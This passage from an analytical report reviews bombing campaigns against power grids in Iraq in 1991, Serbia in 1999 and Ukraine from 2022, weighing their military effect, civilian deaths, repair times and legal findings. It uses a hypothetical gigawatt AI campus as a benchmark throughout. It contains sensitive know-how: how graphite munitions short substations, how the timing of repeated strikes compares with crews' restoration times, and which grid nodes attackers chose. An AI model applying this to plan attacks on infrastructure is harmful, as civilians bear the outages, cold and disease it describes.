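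Other prisoners remembered it differently. Bob Simon, a CBS correspondent held for 40 days, reported that the power was off in every prison where he stayed, including the intelligence service's headquarters. Rhonda Cornum, an American army doctor whose helicopter the Iraqis shot down on 27 February, saw no working traffic lights in Baghdad, and surgeons there could not operate on her at first because they had no electricity. The accounts are compatible if they describe different buildings, or if the guards ran the generator only at certain times. They also suggest that interrogators had priority over the hospital, since only the interrogators had light.

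Iraq was well prepared to lose its grid. Iran had bombed its power stations during their 1980–1988 war, and Iraq had responded by moving military communications into bunkers and vehicles with their own diesel generators. On 23 January 1991, General Colin Powell, the most senior American officer, said that Iraqi commanders could still command their forces and were doing it "for the most part, on generator power".

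### Did the blackout paralyse the leadership?

The Air Force had said its aim was "strategic paralysis" of the leadership, and the Defense Department's 1992 report to Congress credited the loss of electricity with helping to reduce Iraq's ability to respond to attacks. This modest claim may well be true of the first nights, because a sudden switch to backup power causes confusion and can disrupt air defence radars and telephone exchanges.

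The Gulf War Air Power Survey looked for signs that the blackout had hampered the leadership or changed how the public felt about the regime, and found no hard evidence of either. Just before the ground war began on 24 February, American intelligence still listed about 45 leadership and communications targets as working. Baghdad had not completely lost contact with its army in Kuwait, and Iraq went on firing missiles until 25 February. The Survey concluded that the regime's ability to function was "neither paralyzed nor broken".

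As in Korea and Vietnam, other bombing made the effect of the power loss hard to isolate. In the same weeks, Allied aircraft made nearly 850 strikes on leadership and communications targets, including buried telephone cables. If orders reached the front slowly, damaged cables would explain the delay at least as well as the loss of power, and researchers had no Iraqi records to check. Revolts broke out in the north and south after the war, but they followed a military defeat as well as a blackout, and Saddam Hussein's forces crushed them.

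Human Rights Watch used the same facts to argue that the attacks were hard to justify. The allies controlled the sky and could strike command posts and weapons factories directly, so cutting power to these sites added little, while civilians had no other source of electricity. It singled out two hydroelectric plants that aircraft attacked in early February, when by its account three-quarters of the country's generating capacity was already damaged or destroyed.

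### Water, sewage and the death toll

Precision weapons kept direct deaths fairly low for a campaign of this size. Greenpeace estimated that bombs killed 2,278 Iraqi civilians. Many more people died afterwards, and it is disputed how many of those deaths the loss of electricity caused.

Iraq's water treatment plants ran on electricity. About three-quarters had diesel generators, but fuel and spare parts were scarce and maintenance workers could not travel. In March 1991 the World Health Organization estimated that Baghdad was getting 5 percent of its normal water supply. The city's sewers relied on 252 electric pumping stations, and when these stopped, sewage backed up into houses and streets. In the south, untreated sewage flowed into the rivers where people without tap water got their drinking water. Typhoid, cholera and gastroenteritis spread.

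The Study Team interviewed mothers in 9,034 households about the births and deaths of their children. It estimated that 104 of every 1,000 children born alive were dying before age five in the first eight months of 1991, up from 28 in the same months of 1990. A Harvard team had projected in May that at least 170,000 children under five would die within a year from the delayed effects of the war. William Arkin of Greenpeace estimated 70,000 to 90,000 additional deaths among Iraqis of all ages between April and December 1991, and later cited a figure of 111,000 from Beth Daponte of the US Census Bureau.

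Griffith did not believe these numbers. He objected that they rested on a household survey rather than hospital cases, and that they ignored the return of electricity in 1991. He also said that 70,000 deaths among 18 million Iraqis, a rate of 388 per 100,000, would be almost 20 times Japan's death rate from dysentery and typhoid in 1944.

The first objection is weak. Interviewing mothers is a standard way to measure child mortality, and hospital records miss children who die at home, as many would have when hospitals had no power or medicine. The second objection has some force, although he dated the recovery too early. The household survey ended in early September, so any estimate for the whole year had to project the earlier death rate into months when supply was improving.

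Griffith's comparison with Japan does not hold up. His figures give 14.3 deaths per 100,000 from one of the two diseases and 20.8 from the other, or 35 together, so the Iraqi rate was about 11 times as high, not 20. He also compared deaths from all causes in Iraq with deaths from only two diseases in Japan. The Allies never targeted the Japanese power system, so Japan still had electricity and is a poor guide to the effects of losing it.

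A better reason for doubt is that the loss of electricity was only one of several causes of the deaths. Sanctions had cut food imports before the bombing began, and by the summer of 1991 food prices had risen at least fifteenfold. Hospitals lacked antibiotics and vaccines. The Study Team's water engineers found that bombs had done little direct damage to the waterworks. At most treatment plants the main problem was a shortage of spare parts and chlorine, while the sewage system suffered more from unreliable power. None of the estimates divides the deaths among these causes, and probably no one could, because the causes made each other worse. Malnutrition, for example, made children with dysentery more likely to die.

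The Air Power Survey blamed the Iraqi government for much of the suffering. The planners had assumed that Saddam Hussein would fall and that the allies would then supply the parts to restore the grid. He stayed in power and refused the UN's conditions for selling oil to buy food and medicine, so the sanctions remained in place. Griffith thought the Survey's argument was legally sound but did not address the main problem, which was that many people abroad believed the deaths had been preventable, whatever the true number. He judged that the damage to world opinion "far outweighed" the military gain.

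## Serbia 1999: graphite munitions, then explosives

The planners of the 1991 campaign wanted Iraq to restore power quickly, but their bombs wrecked boilers and turbines. When NATO attacked Serbia's power system in 1999, it began with graphite munitions, which leave most electrical equipment intact. The first attack cut power to most of the country for less than a day, and three weeks later NATO switched to explosives.

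The war was over Kosovo, a province of Serbia where most people were ethnic Albanians. Serbia was then the larger part of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, whose president, Slobodan Milosevic, had refused a peace plan that would have let NATO troops into the province. NATO began bombing on 24 March, and Milosevic's forces drove some 700,000 Albanians out of Kosovo. NATO aircraft concentrated on air defences and the armed forces until 23 April, when, according to Human Rights Watch, the alliance's leaders agreed to widen the list of targets. The first big attack on the electricity supply came on 2 May.

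Yugoslavia's grid was larger than Iraq's. Its load had peaked at 7,189 MW in December 1998, according to *An Update on the Energy Situation in the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia* (1999), a report by OCHA, the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian aid. A gigawatt AI campus would have drawn about a seventh of that peak.

### How a graphite munition works

Bare metal parts in a substation carry current at high voltage, with only air insulating them from one another. A graphite munition scatters fine conductive filaments over the site, and a filament that bridges the gap between parts causes a short circuit. The current vaporises the filament, but an arc, a channel of hot ionised air, can form in its place and keep conducting.

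Protective relays detect the surge and open circuit breakers, the heavy switches that disconnect the faulty equipment, so most of it survives. But arcs can melt metal surfaces, start fires and in extreme cases cause explosions, according to *CBU-94 "Blackout Bomb"*, an entry on the military reference site GlobalSecurity. If many substations trip at once, the whole grid can collapse.

Operators cannot close the breakers until crews clear the filaments from the equipment, because any left behind would cause another short. Most of the equipment then works as it did before, and the operators restart the grid.

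American forces had first used such filaments in Iraq in January 1991. GlobalSecurity says they knocked out 85 percent of the country's generating capacity. That figure is almost certainly far too high, because the whole campaign, conducted mostly with explosives, knocked out little more than that.

### The attacks of early May

Late on Sunday 2 May, NATO aircraft dropped graphite munitions on the Serbian grid, and about 70 percent of the republic lost power, according to NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea. Neither Shea nor the news reports specified whether this was a share of customers, territory or load, so it cannot be compared directly with the percentages of generating capacity for Iraq or North Vietnam. On 3 May a NATO general admitted to using a new type of bomb but gave no details, according to a news summary from OHR (1999), the office of the international administrator in Bosnia.

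Shea presented the attack as a demonstration that NATO had its "finger on the light switch" and could turn the power off whenever it wanted. The stated military purpose was to keep army and police commanders busy restoring their communications, so that they had less time to direct operations in Kosovo.

Engineers had restored about half of Belgrade's power and water by midday on Monday, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Despite Russian's Visit, Clinton Firm on Kosovo*. Then the grid overloaded and failed again because people ignored broadcast appeals to leave ovens and water heaters off. The newspaper later reported that the outage lasted about 16 hours across most of Serbia. Cole (2000), in *Warplanes*, a column on a military news site, writes that clearing the filaments took about 15 hours.

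NATO repeated the attack on the night of 7 May in response to the repairs, according to GlobalSecurity. Cole reports that crews needed only about four hours to recover from each later attack. This figure is less trustworthy than the earlier 15 hours, because Cole's short item names no sources for it and the Los Angeles Times's count supports only the 15 hours.

Cole attributes the improvement to practice, and some of what the engineers learned is easy to infer. On the first night they had to work out why undamaged equipment kept tripping, and nobody in Serbia had cleaned filaments out of a substation before. By 7 May they knew what to look for, and much of the work was cleaning, which goes faster with more people and an agreed routine. They probably also knew better how to restore the load without a second collapse, though no published account confirms this.

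Wind blew filaments from the ground and nearby trees back onto the equipment, and Cole writes that each gust could amount to a new attack until crews had removed all of them.

These restoration times show why a reversible attack loses value with repetition. To keep the grid down continuously, an attacker would have to strike about every 15 hours at first, but six times a day once the crews needed only four hours. If the attacker struck once a week, a factory or AI campus that got its power back with everyone else would lose 9 percent of its running time with 15-hour outages, but only 2.4 percent with four-hour ones. Each cleanup gives the crews practice, so the attacker risks aircraft on every strike for a shorter outage. Cole says the Americans switched to destroying transformers because of the crews' skill.

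### The switch to explosives

The new attacks began early on Saturday 22 May and continued on the next two nights. The Yugoslav army reported that the first attack cut about 70 percent of Serbia's power. American officials put the loss from the raids at about 80 percent, in a May 1999 news report that the blog space4peace (2022) reposted. They said NATO had struck Serbia's five main transmission stations with high explosive to shut the grid down more completely, and for longer, than before. The damage could take weeks to repair. A Yugoslav government appeal of late May, published by Serbia Info (1999), describes several total breakdowns, caused first by conductive fibres and then by the destruction of stations where the high-voltage lines meet.

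| Attack | Power lost in Serbia | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 May, filaments | About 70% | Half of Belgrade by midday, then a relapse; 15–16 hours in all |
| 7 May, filaments | No figure | About 4 hours |
| 22–24 May, explosives | 70–80% | About 30% of Belgrade after two and a half days |
| 28 May, further raids | "Large parts" of the country | Belgrade at about 6% of normal supply by early June |

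The Belgrade figure for 24 May comes from the deputy mayor, whom the Los Angeles Times interviewed that evening for *Lack of Water, Power Disrupt Life in Belgrade*. It suggests that the forecast of weeks was for full repair, and that operators could still get some electricity to the capital within days by routing it around the damage. But on 28 May, according to Democracy Now!, the Serbian power company EPS reported hits on two key relay stations, which left most of Belgrade without power again. By the beginning of June the city was receiving about 6 percent of its normal supply.

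Attacks cut power to as much as 80 percent of Serbia at a time while destroying 35 percent of its electric power capacity, according to preliminary official figures in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Echoes From Allied Force* (1999). This gap is typical of damage to a transmission grid, and it meant that Serbia's supply could recover faster than Iraq's.

Belgrade's water supply failed along with its electricity. The city of two million had seven reservoirs that worked without electric pumps, but on 24 May these held only a few hours' supply. Another 12 held about a week's worth, but their pumps had no power. The city sent out 50 street-cleaning tankers with water, first to hospitals and bakeries and then to homes. Major hospitals ran on generators and carried water in buckets, while some small clinics had no power until Monday afternoon.

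### The winter of 1999 to 2000

When the bombing stopped on 10 June, it was unclear whether Serbia could get through the winter. Electricity heated about half of Yugoslav homes directly, and another quarter depended on district heating plants with electric pumps. Yugoslavia was under sanctions and had almost no money for spare parts. Britain's development secretary told Parliament that Britain would not support repairs to Serbia's utilities until Serbia had a democratic government.

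Crews improvised, as they had in Iraq, by moving transformers and other equipment between sites. In January 2000 a UN team visited the mining town of Bor, where the bombing had destroyed a substation. One of its transformers survived because it was away for repair. OCHA reported that this transformer restored the substation to half its old capacity. It supplied the copper mine, the town's sanitation pumps and the plant that heated 97 percent of the town.

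At the end of October OCHA expected serious shortages. It forecast demand of about 120 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day in December and January, with domestic production of less than 90 GWh and imports of perhaps 10 GWh, leaving at least a sixth of demand unmet. Yet on 24 December, when temperatures fell to minus 14 degrees, OCHA put consumption at 143 GWh, only 4 percent below the busiest day of the previous winter.

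Imports made most of the difference. OCHA's *Third Update on the Energy Situation in the FR of Yugoslavia* reported that by January the power company was buying as much as 30 GWh a day from neighbouring countries, up to a quarter of all consumption and three times what had seemed possible in the autumn. If 30 GWh was a quarter of consumption, Serbia and Montenegro were producing about 90 GWh a day themselves, close to the forecast for their own plants.

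According to OCHA, Yugoslavia used 136 GWh a day in December 1998, of which it imported more than 20, and Kosovo's power stations produced around 10. The rest of the country therefore generated at most about 106 GWh. By this rough estimate, 90 GWh was a recovery to roughly 85 percent of the earlier output within eight months of the first attack. The bombing did not cause all of the remaining gap, because Serbian plants had also gone without proper maintenance for years and were short of coal and fuel oil. Heavy rain helped the recovery by filling the rivers that drove the hydroelectric plants.

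Luck and outside money mattered a good deal. The Humanitarian Practice Network's *Oil…and Water*, an article on the aid effort, attributes the escape to a mild winter, a large Chinese grant that paid for energy, leaky sanctions and the return of Russian gas. Foreign help with repairs, chiefly spare parts from Switzerland, made a small difference. The following winter was worse. CBS News' *Yugoslavia's Power Crisis* reported blackouts of eight to ten hours under the government that replaced Milosevic, although by then the effects of the bombing are hard to separate from those of neglect.

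Central Belgrade hardly noticed the shortage, while some towns and villages went without power for two or three days at a time. The authorities restricted industry in many areas to lower peak demand, whereas North Korea in 1952 had served industry first. The mine at Bor kept its supply. Its copper helped pay for electricity from Slovakia, so cutting it off would have left the grid with less power. A gigawatt campus would have used 24 GWh a day, a fifth of the country's daily winter consumption and most of what Serbia could import. Serbia could have kept one running only by imposing much harsher cuts on everyone else.

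### Did the blackouts make Milosevic settle?

Milosevic accepted NATO's terms on 3 June, 12 days after the explosive attacks on the grid began. The best-known argument that the attacks on infrastructure moved him is in *The Conflict Over Kosovo* (Hosmer 2001), a study by the research institute RAND for the US Air Force. Hosmer thinks Milosevic settled mainly because he feared what NATO would bomb next. On 2 June envoys from Russia and Finland presented terms that Russia endorsed, and Milosevic took them as an ultimatum. He said afterwards that refusing would have given NATO a licence for "even more massive bombing". Ljubisa Ristic, a political ally, said this was the last moment to save Belgrade from a more permanent loss of its bridges, electricity and infrastructure.

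Hosmer judges that a long blackout was the most worrying prospect, because by winter it would have left most homes without heat as well as water and spoiled the food that more than half of Yugoslavs kept in deep freezers. Milosevic considered how every decision would affect his hold on power, and he could not count on the public to tolerate such hardship for long.

Hosmer also argues that the blackouts put pressure on the people around Milosevic, though the evidence for this is thinner. An opposition politician complained in May that the government had electricity and water in its bunker, much as Saddam Hussein's interrogators had kept their lights on in Baghdad. But when the bombing ended, prominent members of the establishment were installing private generators and digging wells, presumably because their families had gone without power and water.

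Other writers give more weight to the threat of a ground invasion. Books on the war by Doder and Branson and by Daalder and O'Hanlon treat it as a key factor, and a senior Yugoslav official told American government auditors that it was the primary one. Hosmer replies that the books cite no Serbian sources, that NATO would have needed two or three months to assemble enough troops, and that neither Milosevic nor the officials interviewed soon after the decision mentioned an invasion. The official's statement to the auditors, which Hosmer reports in a footnote, counts against his view, but it comes from one unnamed person, while Hosmer relies on several named ones.

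The effect of losing Russian support is harder to separate from that of the bombing. Milosevic had expected Russia to press NATO to stop, and once the Russian envoy endorsed NATO's main demands, he had little reason to hope for a better offer. The terms also included concessions he could present at home. NATO troops would enter only Kosovo, whereas the earlier plan had given them access to all of Yugoslavia, and the new terms left out any suggestion of a referendum on the province's future.

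The theory that blackouts would turn the public against its leaders has less support. Cole thought the filament attacks had failed to stir up discontent, and Belgrade residents told the Los Angeles Times much the same thing during the long blackout in May. One engineer asked whether NATO really believed that "dying Serbs can challenge the regime", and another said the bombs were uniting people against America, though his mother only wanted it to end. Hosmer finds that people grew tired of the war about a month into the bombing, before the first blackout. Protests in several southern towns were about casualties among local soldiers. None of the demonstrations seriously threatened the government, though Hosmer believes the general weariness made it safe for Milosevic to give way.

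Hosmer acknowledges that the conclusions are partly speculative, because no Yugoslav documents or detailed oral histories are available to test them. Much of the case rests on what Milosevic and his associates said afterwards, and a leader who had just lost a province had reason to say that he had saved his people from destruction. Only 19 of the roughly 421 fixed targets NATO attacked were power facilities, and the bombing also took out about 50 bridges and both oil refineries. The threat to the electricity supply probably contributed to the settlement, but no one can say how much. The filament attacks did not bring it about by themselves, since Milosevic held out for a month after the first one.

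Serbia looks like an exception to Griffith's rule that governments value what they fight over more than their power stations, but NATO's demands were limited. Milosevic gave up control of Kosovo and stayed in office for another 16 months. A government that believed its survival depended on an AI project would give up more by stopping it.

Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran NATO's air war, thought the alliance had wasted its best weapon by waiting. *The Balkan Air War*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes him as wanting to have "turned the lights out" in Belgrade on the first night. Hosmer doubts that this would have shortened the war as much as its supporters claim, because Russia needed time to change its position and Milosevic needed time to see that NATO would not split. A heavy attack at the start might also have convinced Milosevic that he had little left to lose.

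## Ukraine from 2022: the damage and the outages

Russia began attacking Ukraine's grid in September 2022, in the seventh month of its invasion, and was still doing so in December 2026. NATO's attacks on Serbia's grid lasted about five weeks.

By early 2026 Russia had carried out at least 64 massive attacks on the energy system, using about 12,700 drones and 2,900 missiles, according to DiXi Group, a Ukrainian energy think tank. Russia launched more than four-fifths of those weapons in 2025 and the first weeks of 2026. DiXi counts only coordinated strikes with dozens or hundreds of weapons. *Racing against the next winter* (2026), a study by the Warsaw research institute OSW, cites the energy ministry's count of 5,796 attacks on the power system up to 24 February 2026, which must include the small strikes that hit the frontline regions almost daily.

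Ukraine publishes little detail about its power plants under martial law. Analysts work from ministers' statements, news reports, satellite images and schedules of planned power cuts, so the wartime capacity figures are estimates.

### How much capacity Ukraine had

Before the invasion Ukraine had roughly 38 GW of available dispatchable capacity, according to *Ukraine's energy security*, a pre-winter assessment that the International Energy Agency (IEA) published in late 2025. Dispatchable plants are those that operators can run when needed, such as nuclear, coal, gas and hydroelectric stations, unlike wind and solar farms. Demand in the war's winters has peaked at about 18 GW, so Ukraine started with a large reserve, as Iraq had in 1990. Much of that reserve was in old coal plants.

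Other accounts start from nearly 60 GW, the nameplate capacity of everything connected to the grid. That includes wind and solar power, which *Electricity and gas supply in Ukraine* (Carr, Kalynych and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the think tank Green Deal Ukraina, puts at 9.6 GW in January 2022. Most of the remaining difference is probably coal and gas units that were listed but could not run. *Russia's attacks push Ukraine's energy system to the brink* (Léry Moffat, 2026), a Kyiv Independent article that also draws on Green Deal Ukraina, gives a third figure of "over 40 gigawatts" of installed capacity without renewables.

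If 12 GW is left, the loss is 68 percent of 38 GW or 80 percent of 60 GW. The 80 percent figure is misleading because the 60 GW includes wind and solar, while the 12 GW excludes them.

| Date | Available capacity without wind and solar | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 38 GW | |
| After the first year of war | 19 GW | Occupation of plants, and strikes |
| End of spring 2024 | 12 GW | Strikes on thermal and hydroelectric plants |
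| Before winter 2024–25 | 15 GW | Repairs |
| Before winter 2025–26 | 17.6 GW (ministry's forecast) | Repairs and new plants |
| Mid-November 2025 | Under 13 GW | Strikes on coal plants |
| Early 2026 | About 12 GW | Further strikes, partly offset by repairs |

The first five rows follow the IEA, the sixth Carr and colleagues, and the last Léry Moffat.

The first 19 GW that Ukraine lost includes 6 GW from the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which the Russian army captured. Bombing therefore accounts for at most 13 GW.

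OSW estimates that strikes damaged or destroyed about 9 GW during the 2025–26 heating season, more than half the capacity available beforehand. Available capacity in the table fell by only about 5.6 GW because the table records what was left after repairs, while OSW adds up all the damage. Crews brought back about 1.4 GW between December and January alone.

### The first winter: substations

In the first months of the war, Russia aimed at oil refineries and fuel depots. It began striking the electricity system on 11 September 2022 in the Kharkiv region, in the north-east, and extended the strikes to the whole country in October. It used mainly cruise missiles. Russia hit power stations too, but Carr and colleagues found that that winter's attacks concentrated on the transmission grid, particularly high-voltage substations, to try to disrupt the whole system.

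This worked for a short time. An attack on 15 November cut off about 10 million customers in Kyiv and 17 regions. Another on 23 November brought down the national grid and left the vast majority of customers without electricity. DiXi records no other collapse on that scale in the three campaigns that followed, up to early 2026.

The November collapse was a blackout rather than a shortage, because Ukraine still had enough power stations to meet demand. When the attacks ended in March 2023, Ukraine had about 19 GW of generating capacity, barely more than the 18 GW it would need at the peak of the next winter, so any further loss would lead to rationing.

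### Spring 2024: power stations

When Russia resumed large-scale attacks in March 2024, it turned to thermal and hydroelectric plants. Carr and colleagues point out that a power station costs more than a substation and takes longer to restore, as in Iraq. The strikes also grew, from up to 150 weapons in a single attack between March and June to more than 230 in one attack in August.

By the end of spring Ukraine had 12 GW of generating capacity left. It had spent 2023 repairing plants, so the attacks must have knocked out more than the 7 GW difference between 19 and 12 GW. Rolling power cuts followed across the country, and electricity imports from its European neighbours rose steeply.

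A third campaign ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and added gas production to the targets. Its effect on electricity was milder. Ukraine had restored about 3 GW before the cold months, and a warm winter held peak demand to 16.5 GW. Strikes on energy paused in the spring, and from June to September 2025 the country exported more electricity than it imported.

### October 2025 to March 2026: heat and power

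Russia opened its fourth campaign in July 2025 with strikes on gas production and storage. On 10 October it damaged several thermal plants in Kyiv and left 800,000 residents without power. From late October it concentrated on electricity and heating. Strikes in November hit coal plants hardest, and available capacity fell below 13 GW for the first time since April 2024.

Russia also attacked combined heat and power plants, which generate electricity and pipe the leftover heat as hot water to apartment blocks. Losing one in winter removes a generator from the grid and raises demand, because residents plug in electric heaters. In November 2025 Carr and colleagues simulated the Ukrainian power system. Assuming no further attacks, they expected operators to cut supply in 35 percent of the winter's hours, by up to 5.5 GW, and to leave about 2 terawatt-hours (TWh) of demand unmet. When they included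 households replacing lost district heating with electric heaters, cuts occurred in about half of the hours, the largest rose to 6.5 GW and unmet demand reached 3 TWh.

Other strikes targeted the equipment that carries power from areas with a surplus to areas with a shortage. Three nuclear plants in western and central Ukraine provide some 7.7 GW, about half of the country's remaining capacity. Russia struck substations that carry their power to the grid, though not the plants themselves, and in at least seven attacks reactors had to cut their output or shut down. It also attacked transmission lines in western Ukraine, which limited the delivery of imported electricity.

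The scale of the attacks was also new. In January 2026 Russia launched 4,442 drones and 135 missiles at Ukraine, most of them at energy infrastructure. Four massive attacks that month mainly targeted Kyiv.

### The shortage of 15 January 2026

On 15 January, according to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, demand was around 18 GW and the system could supply only about 11 GW, a shortfall of about 7 GW, or 39 percent.

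If operators had shared the 7 GW shortage equally for a whole day, every customer would have been without power for 9.3 hours. But operators protect priority users, whose total demand is not public. If that demand was 6 GW, the other customers needed 12 GW and had 5 GW to share, so they would have been without power for 14 hours a day.

That estimate is probably too high for a national average. The 18 GW was a peak, and if demand had dropped to 14 GW for eight hours overnight, the cuts would have averaged about 12 hours a day. It is also unclear whether the 11 GW included imports, which could then supply about 2 GW. If it did not, the shortfall was about 5 GW, and with 6 GW protected the cuts come to 10 hours a day. Carr and colleagues found that operators had planned cuts of about that length across the country for 13 January, two days earlier.

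Some customers had no power for up to 20 hours a day. A national shortage of 7 GW would cause cuts that long only if the authorities exempted 9.6 GW of demand from the cuts, more than half of the total. Damage to local networks is a better explanation.

By the same arithmetic, a 1 GW AI campus running as a priority user would have raised total demand to 19 GW and the shortfall to 8 GW. Cuts for unprotected customers would have risen from 14 hours a day to 16.

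The government declared a state of emergency in the electricity sector on 16 January. Power cuts, an emergency measure in earlier winters, became a routine part of running the system. On 12 February the energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, forecast peak demand of 16.4 GW against 12.3 GW from domestic plants and imports. He put the deficit at 4.3 to 4.5 GW, slightly more than the difference between those figures, and at 5 to 6 GW on the coldest days.

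### Who went without

Besides the planned cuts, Ukraine had unplanned outages. On 31 January they cascaded across seven regions and into neighbouring Moldova. OSW attributes such failures to the combination of the strikes and the harsh winter. Smaller breakdowns, sometimes affecting a single district or building, continued after the cold had passed, and parts of Kyiv lost power again on 22 March. Switching customers off and on every day also wears out equipment, so OSW expects these faults to become more common.

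Kyiv, Odesa and the cities on the eastern bank of the Dnieper suffered most, and some outages lasted more than 24 hours. Outages were less severe in central and western Ukraine. The working nuclear plants and the import lines are in the west and centre, while the front is in the east and south. Before the winter, the IEA warned that attacks were increasingly separating the well-supplied west from the east. A campus near the western border would have been much more likely to keep power than one in Kharkiv, whatever its official priority.

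In Kyiv the loss of heat was as serious as the loss of light. Several times, outages lasting days left about 6,000 of the city's 11,000 apartment blocks unheated, affecting some 2 million people. In early February an attack destroyed one of the city's big heat and power plants, and about 1,100 blocks lost their heating permanently. Temperatures in many flats fell to 12°C. Staff had to drain the radiators to keep them from freezing, and many of the old pipes burst and flooded the buildings when staff refilled them with hot water.

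### Weakened but never paralysed

OSW concluded that Russia had again failed to paralyse the power system but had weakened it significantly. Even on 15 January, one of the worst days, Ukraine had 11 GW, enough to meet about 60 percent of its peak demand. By mid-March, households had some days without any cuts.

The shortage also looks smaller over a longer period. Early in 2026 Ukraine's central bank expected the country to lack 6 percent of the electricity it needed that year, and estimated that this could take 0.4 percentage points off economic growth. This is far below the 39 percent of 15 January because the annual figure includes summer nights, when the plants have output to spare. The peak shortage determines how many customers lose power on a January evening. A campus with the first claim on electricity could have run through most of that year.

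Russia's strikes appear to have achieved less than the coalition's did in Iraq, but Iraq's system was much smaller and the coalition controlled the airspace. Russia has had to fire from a distance through air defences, and the months between its campaigns gave Ukraine time to make repairs. Russia has also left the nuclear plants themselves alone, so Ukraine kept a large amount of generation that Russia could reduce only by attacking the network around the plants.

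The outages were severe partly because Ukraine had its coldest January in more than a decade. Vladyslav Mikhnych of Green Deal Ukraina told the Kyiv Independent that peak demand is about 16.5 GW when the temperature is around freezing and 18 GW at minus 20°C. With 12 GW of generation, the cold widened the shortfall from 4.5 GW to 6 GW without any further Russian damage. The same damage would have caused shorter outages in the previous winter, which was mild.

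Most drones carry too little explosive to destroy a large facility, and according to OSW, crews can usually repair the damage within several hours to half a day. Ballistic missiles are more destructive and much harder to stop. Ukraine has learned to shoot down drones and cruise missiles with machine guns, fighter aircraft and interceptor drones, but only the PAC-3 missile, fired by the American Patriot system, can stop a Russian ballistic missile. Ukraine had received about 650 PAC-3s since 2022.

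Manufacturers make about 620 of these interceptors a year. The combatants used more than that in the first two weeks of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. OSW warned in the spring that American forces would probably get new ones first, and that in the worst case Ukraine could lose key power and heating plants the following winter.

### Autumn 2026

Russia began a new series of strikes in September 2026. By 21 November the energy ministry had counted more than 1,000 strikes on the energy sector, according to ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026). Four regions (Dnipropetrovsk, Kyiv, Sumy and Zhytomyr) had each taken more than 100. Most of the country had hourly power cuts, and one elderly woman in Kyiv had electricity for only a few hours a day.

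Russia was again concentrating on substations, as in the first winter, but its purpose seems to have changed. In 2022 Ukraine had generators to spare, and an attack on the network could at most cause a temporary collapse. In 2026 about half of the generation it had left was nuclear. Hryhorii Plachkov, a former head of Ukraine's nuclear regulator, argued in NV's *Russia aims to cut consumers off from nuclear plants by striking substations* (2026) that Russia wanted to separate customers from that supply, and that even concrete shelters around substation equipment might not withstand systematic attack. He inferred the aim from the pattern of strikes. Intercepted Russian plans for systematic attacks on generation and transmission, which the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, described on 7 November, give his inference some support.

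Oleksandr Danylyuk, an associate fellow at the British defence institute RUSI, thinks the goal is "cumulative economic damage and urban destabilization". In Griffith's terms, that combines attacks on production and on morale. He thought attacking production could work in a long war, but he did not think attacking morale could work.

Damage to the network caused local shortages. At the beginning of December, broken equipment limited power delivery around Kyiv and Dnipro, and operators in the Kharkiv region made emergency cuts because the voltage had dropped, according to *Атаки на енергетику* (2026), from the Ukrainian news digest h.ua. An attack on Kyiv on 2 December killed three energy workers, and ten more were in hospital with injuries from strikes there and in two other regions. The energy minister accused Russia of deliberately hitting repair crews, Vivdych (2026) reported on 4 December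 in *Fix it, get hit again*. On 5 December strikes had left customers in six regions without power, and most regions still had hourly cuts, according to h.ua's *Обстріли знеструмили шість областей України, поранено енергетиків* (2026).

DiXi expects the shortage to last until the end of March 2027 even if Russia makes no more major strikes. Its forecast, summarised in Izvestia Ukraine's *Погодинні відключення світла в Україні триватимуть до кінця березня 2027 року* (2026), is for a shortfall of up to 6.7 GW at peak times and up to 5.25 TWh of unmet demand over the winter, or 11 to 12 percent of the total. Power would be short in more than two-thirds of the winter's hours. A year earlier, also assuming no further attacks, Carr and colleagues had expected a shortage in 35 percent of hours and about 6 percent of demand unmet. The methods differ, but the comparison suggests that Ukraine entered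 its fifth winter of attacks in a worse position than its fourth.

### The warrants and the UN finding

The International Criminal Court (ICC) has issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians over the first winter's attacks. On 5 March 2024 it announced warrants for Sergei Kobylash, who had commanded Russia's long-range bombers, and Viktor Sokolov, who had commanded its Black Sea Fleet (Cyprus Mail, *ICC issues arrest warrants for two Russian commanders*, 2024). These warrants included the first charge of a crime against humanity in the court's Ukraine investigation (PBS, *International court seeks the arrest of 2 Russian officers*).

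On 24 June 2024 the ICC's judges also issued arrest warrants for Sergei Shoigu, defence minister at the time of the strikes, and Valery Gerasimov, chief of the general staff. The court's press release, *Situation in Ukraine* (2024), lists three charges: directing attacks at civilian objects, causing excessive incidental harm to civilians, and the crime against humanity of inhumane acts. All the warrants concern strikes on power plants and substations between 10 October 2022 and 9 March 2023, so they don't cover the 2024 campaign against power stations or the later attacks on city heating.

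The judges accepted that some of the installations might have been legitimate military targets, but found reasonable grounds to believe that the expected harm to civilians from striking even those was "clearly excessive" compared with the military advantage. By this reasoning, someone who attacked a shared grid to idle one facility would have to justify the harm to everyone else on the network, even if the facility itself was a proper target.

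The warrants do not establish guilt, and they have had little practical effect. The court cannot arrest suspects itself, and Russia is not a member. Russia's Security Council called the warrant for Shoigu "insignificant", according to the BBC's *War crimes arrest warrants issued for top Russian officials*.

The United Nations inquiry has gone further than the court by covering the later winters. In 2023 the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, which the UN Human Rights Council had set up a year before, found that the attacks on the grid "may amount to crimes against humanity" and recommended more investigation, as UN News' *Russia's energy grid attacks, torture in Ukraine, could be crimes against humanity* reported. On 26 October 2026 the commission concluded that the attacks were crimes against humanity, according to the United Nations in Ukraine's *Russian authorities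 committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine's energy infrastructure* (2026). It found that Russia had acted on a state policy to deprive civilians of electricity and the services that depend on it, and to make them suffer. It also found that the commanders knew the heating plants they attacked were indispensable to the people of large cities in winter.

The commission relied on officials, doctors, charities and the accounts of 255 people in nine regions who lived through the winter of 2025–26, when temperatures fell to minus 21°C. A 53-year-old man in Kyiv described trying to stay awake at night for fear of dying of cold. Older people who could not risk being trapped in a lift by a power cut stayed in unheated flats during air raids.

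Russia does not recognise the commission's mandate and called its findings the product of "falsified data", according to ABC News' *Russia committed war crimes in Ukraine by attacking energy grid* (2026). It says it strikes only military targets or those that serve the Ukrainian armed forces. The commission also looked at Ukrainian attacks on energy facilities in Russia and the occupied territories, but could not investigate their effects because Russia refused it access.

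## Ukraine from 2022: how power was restored

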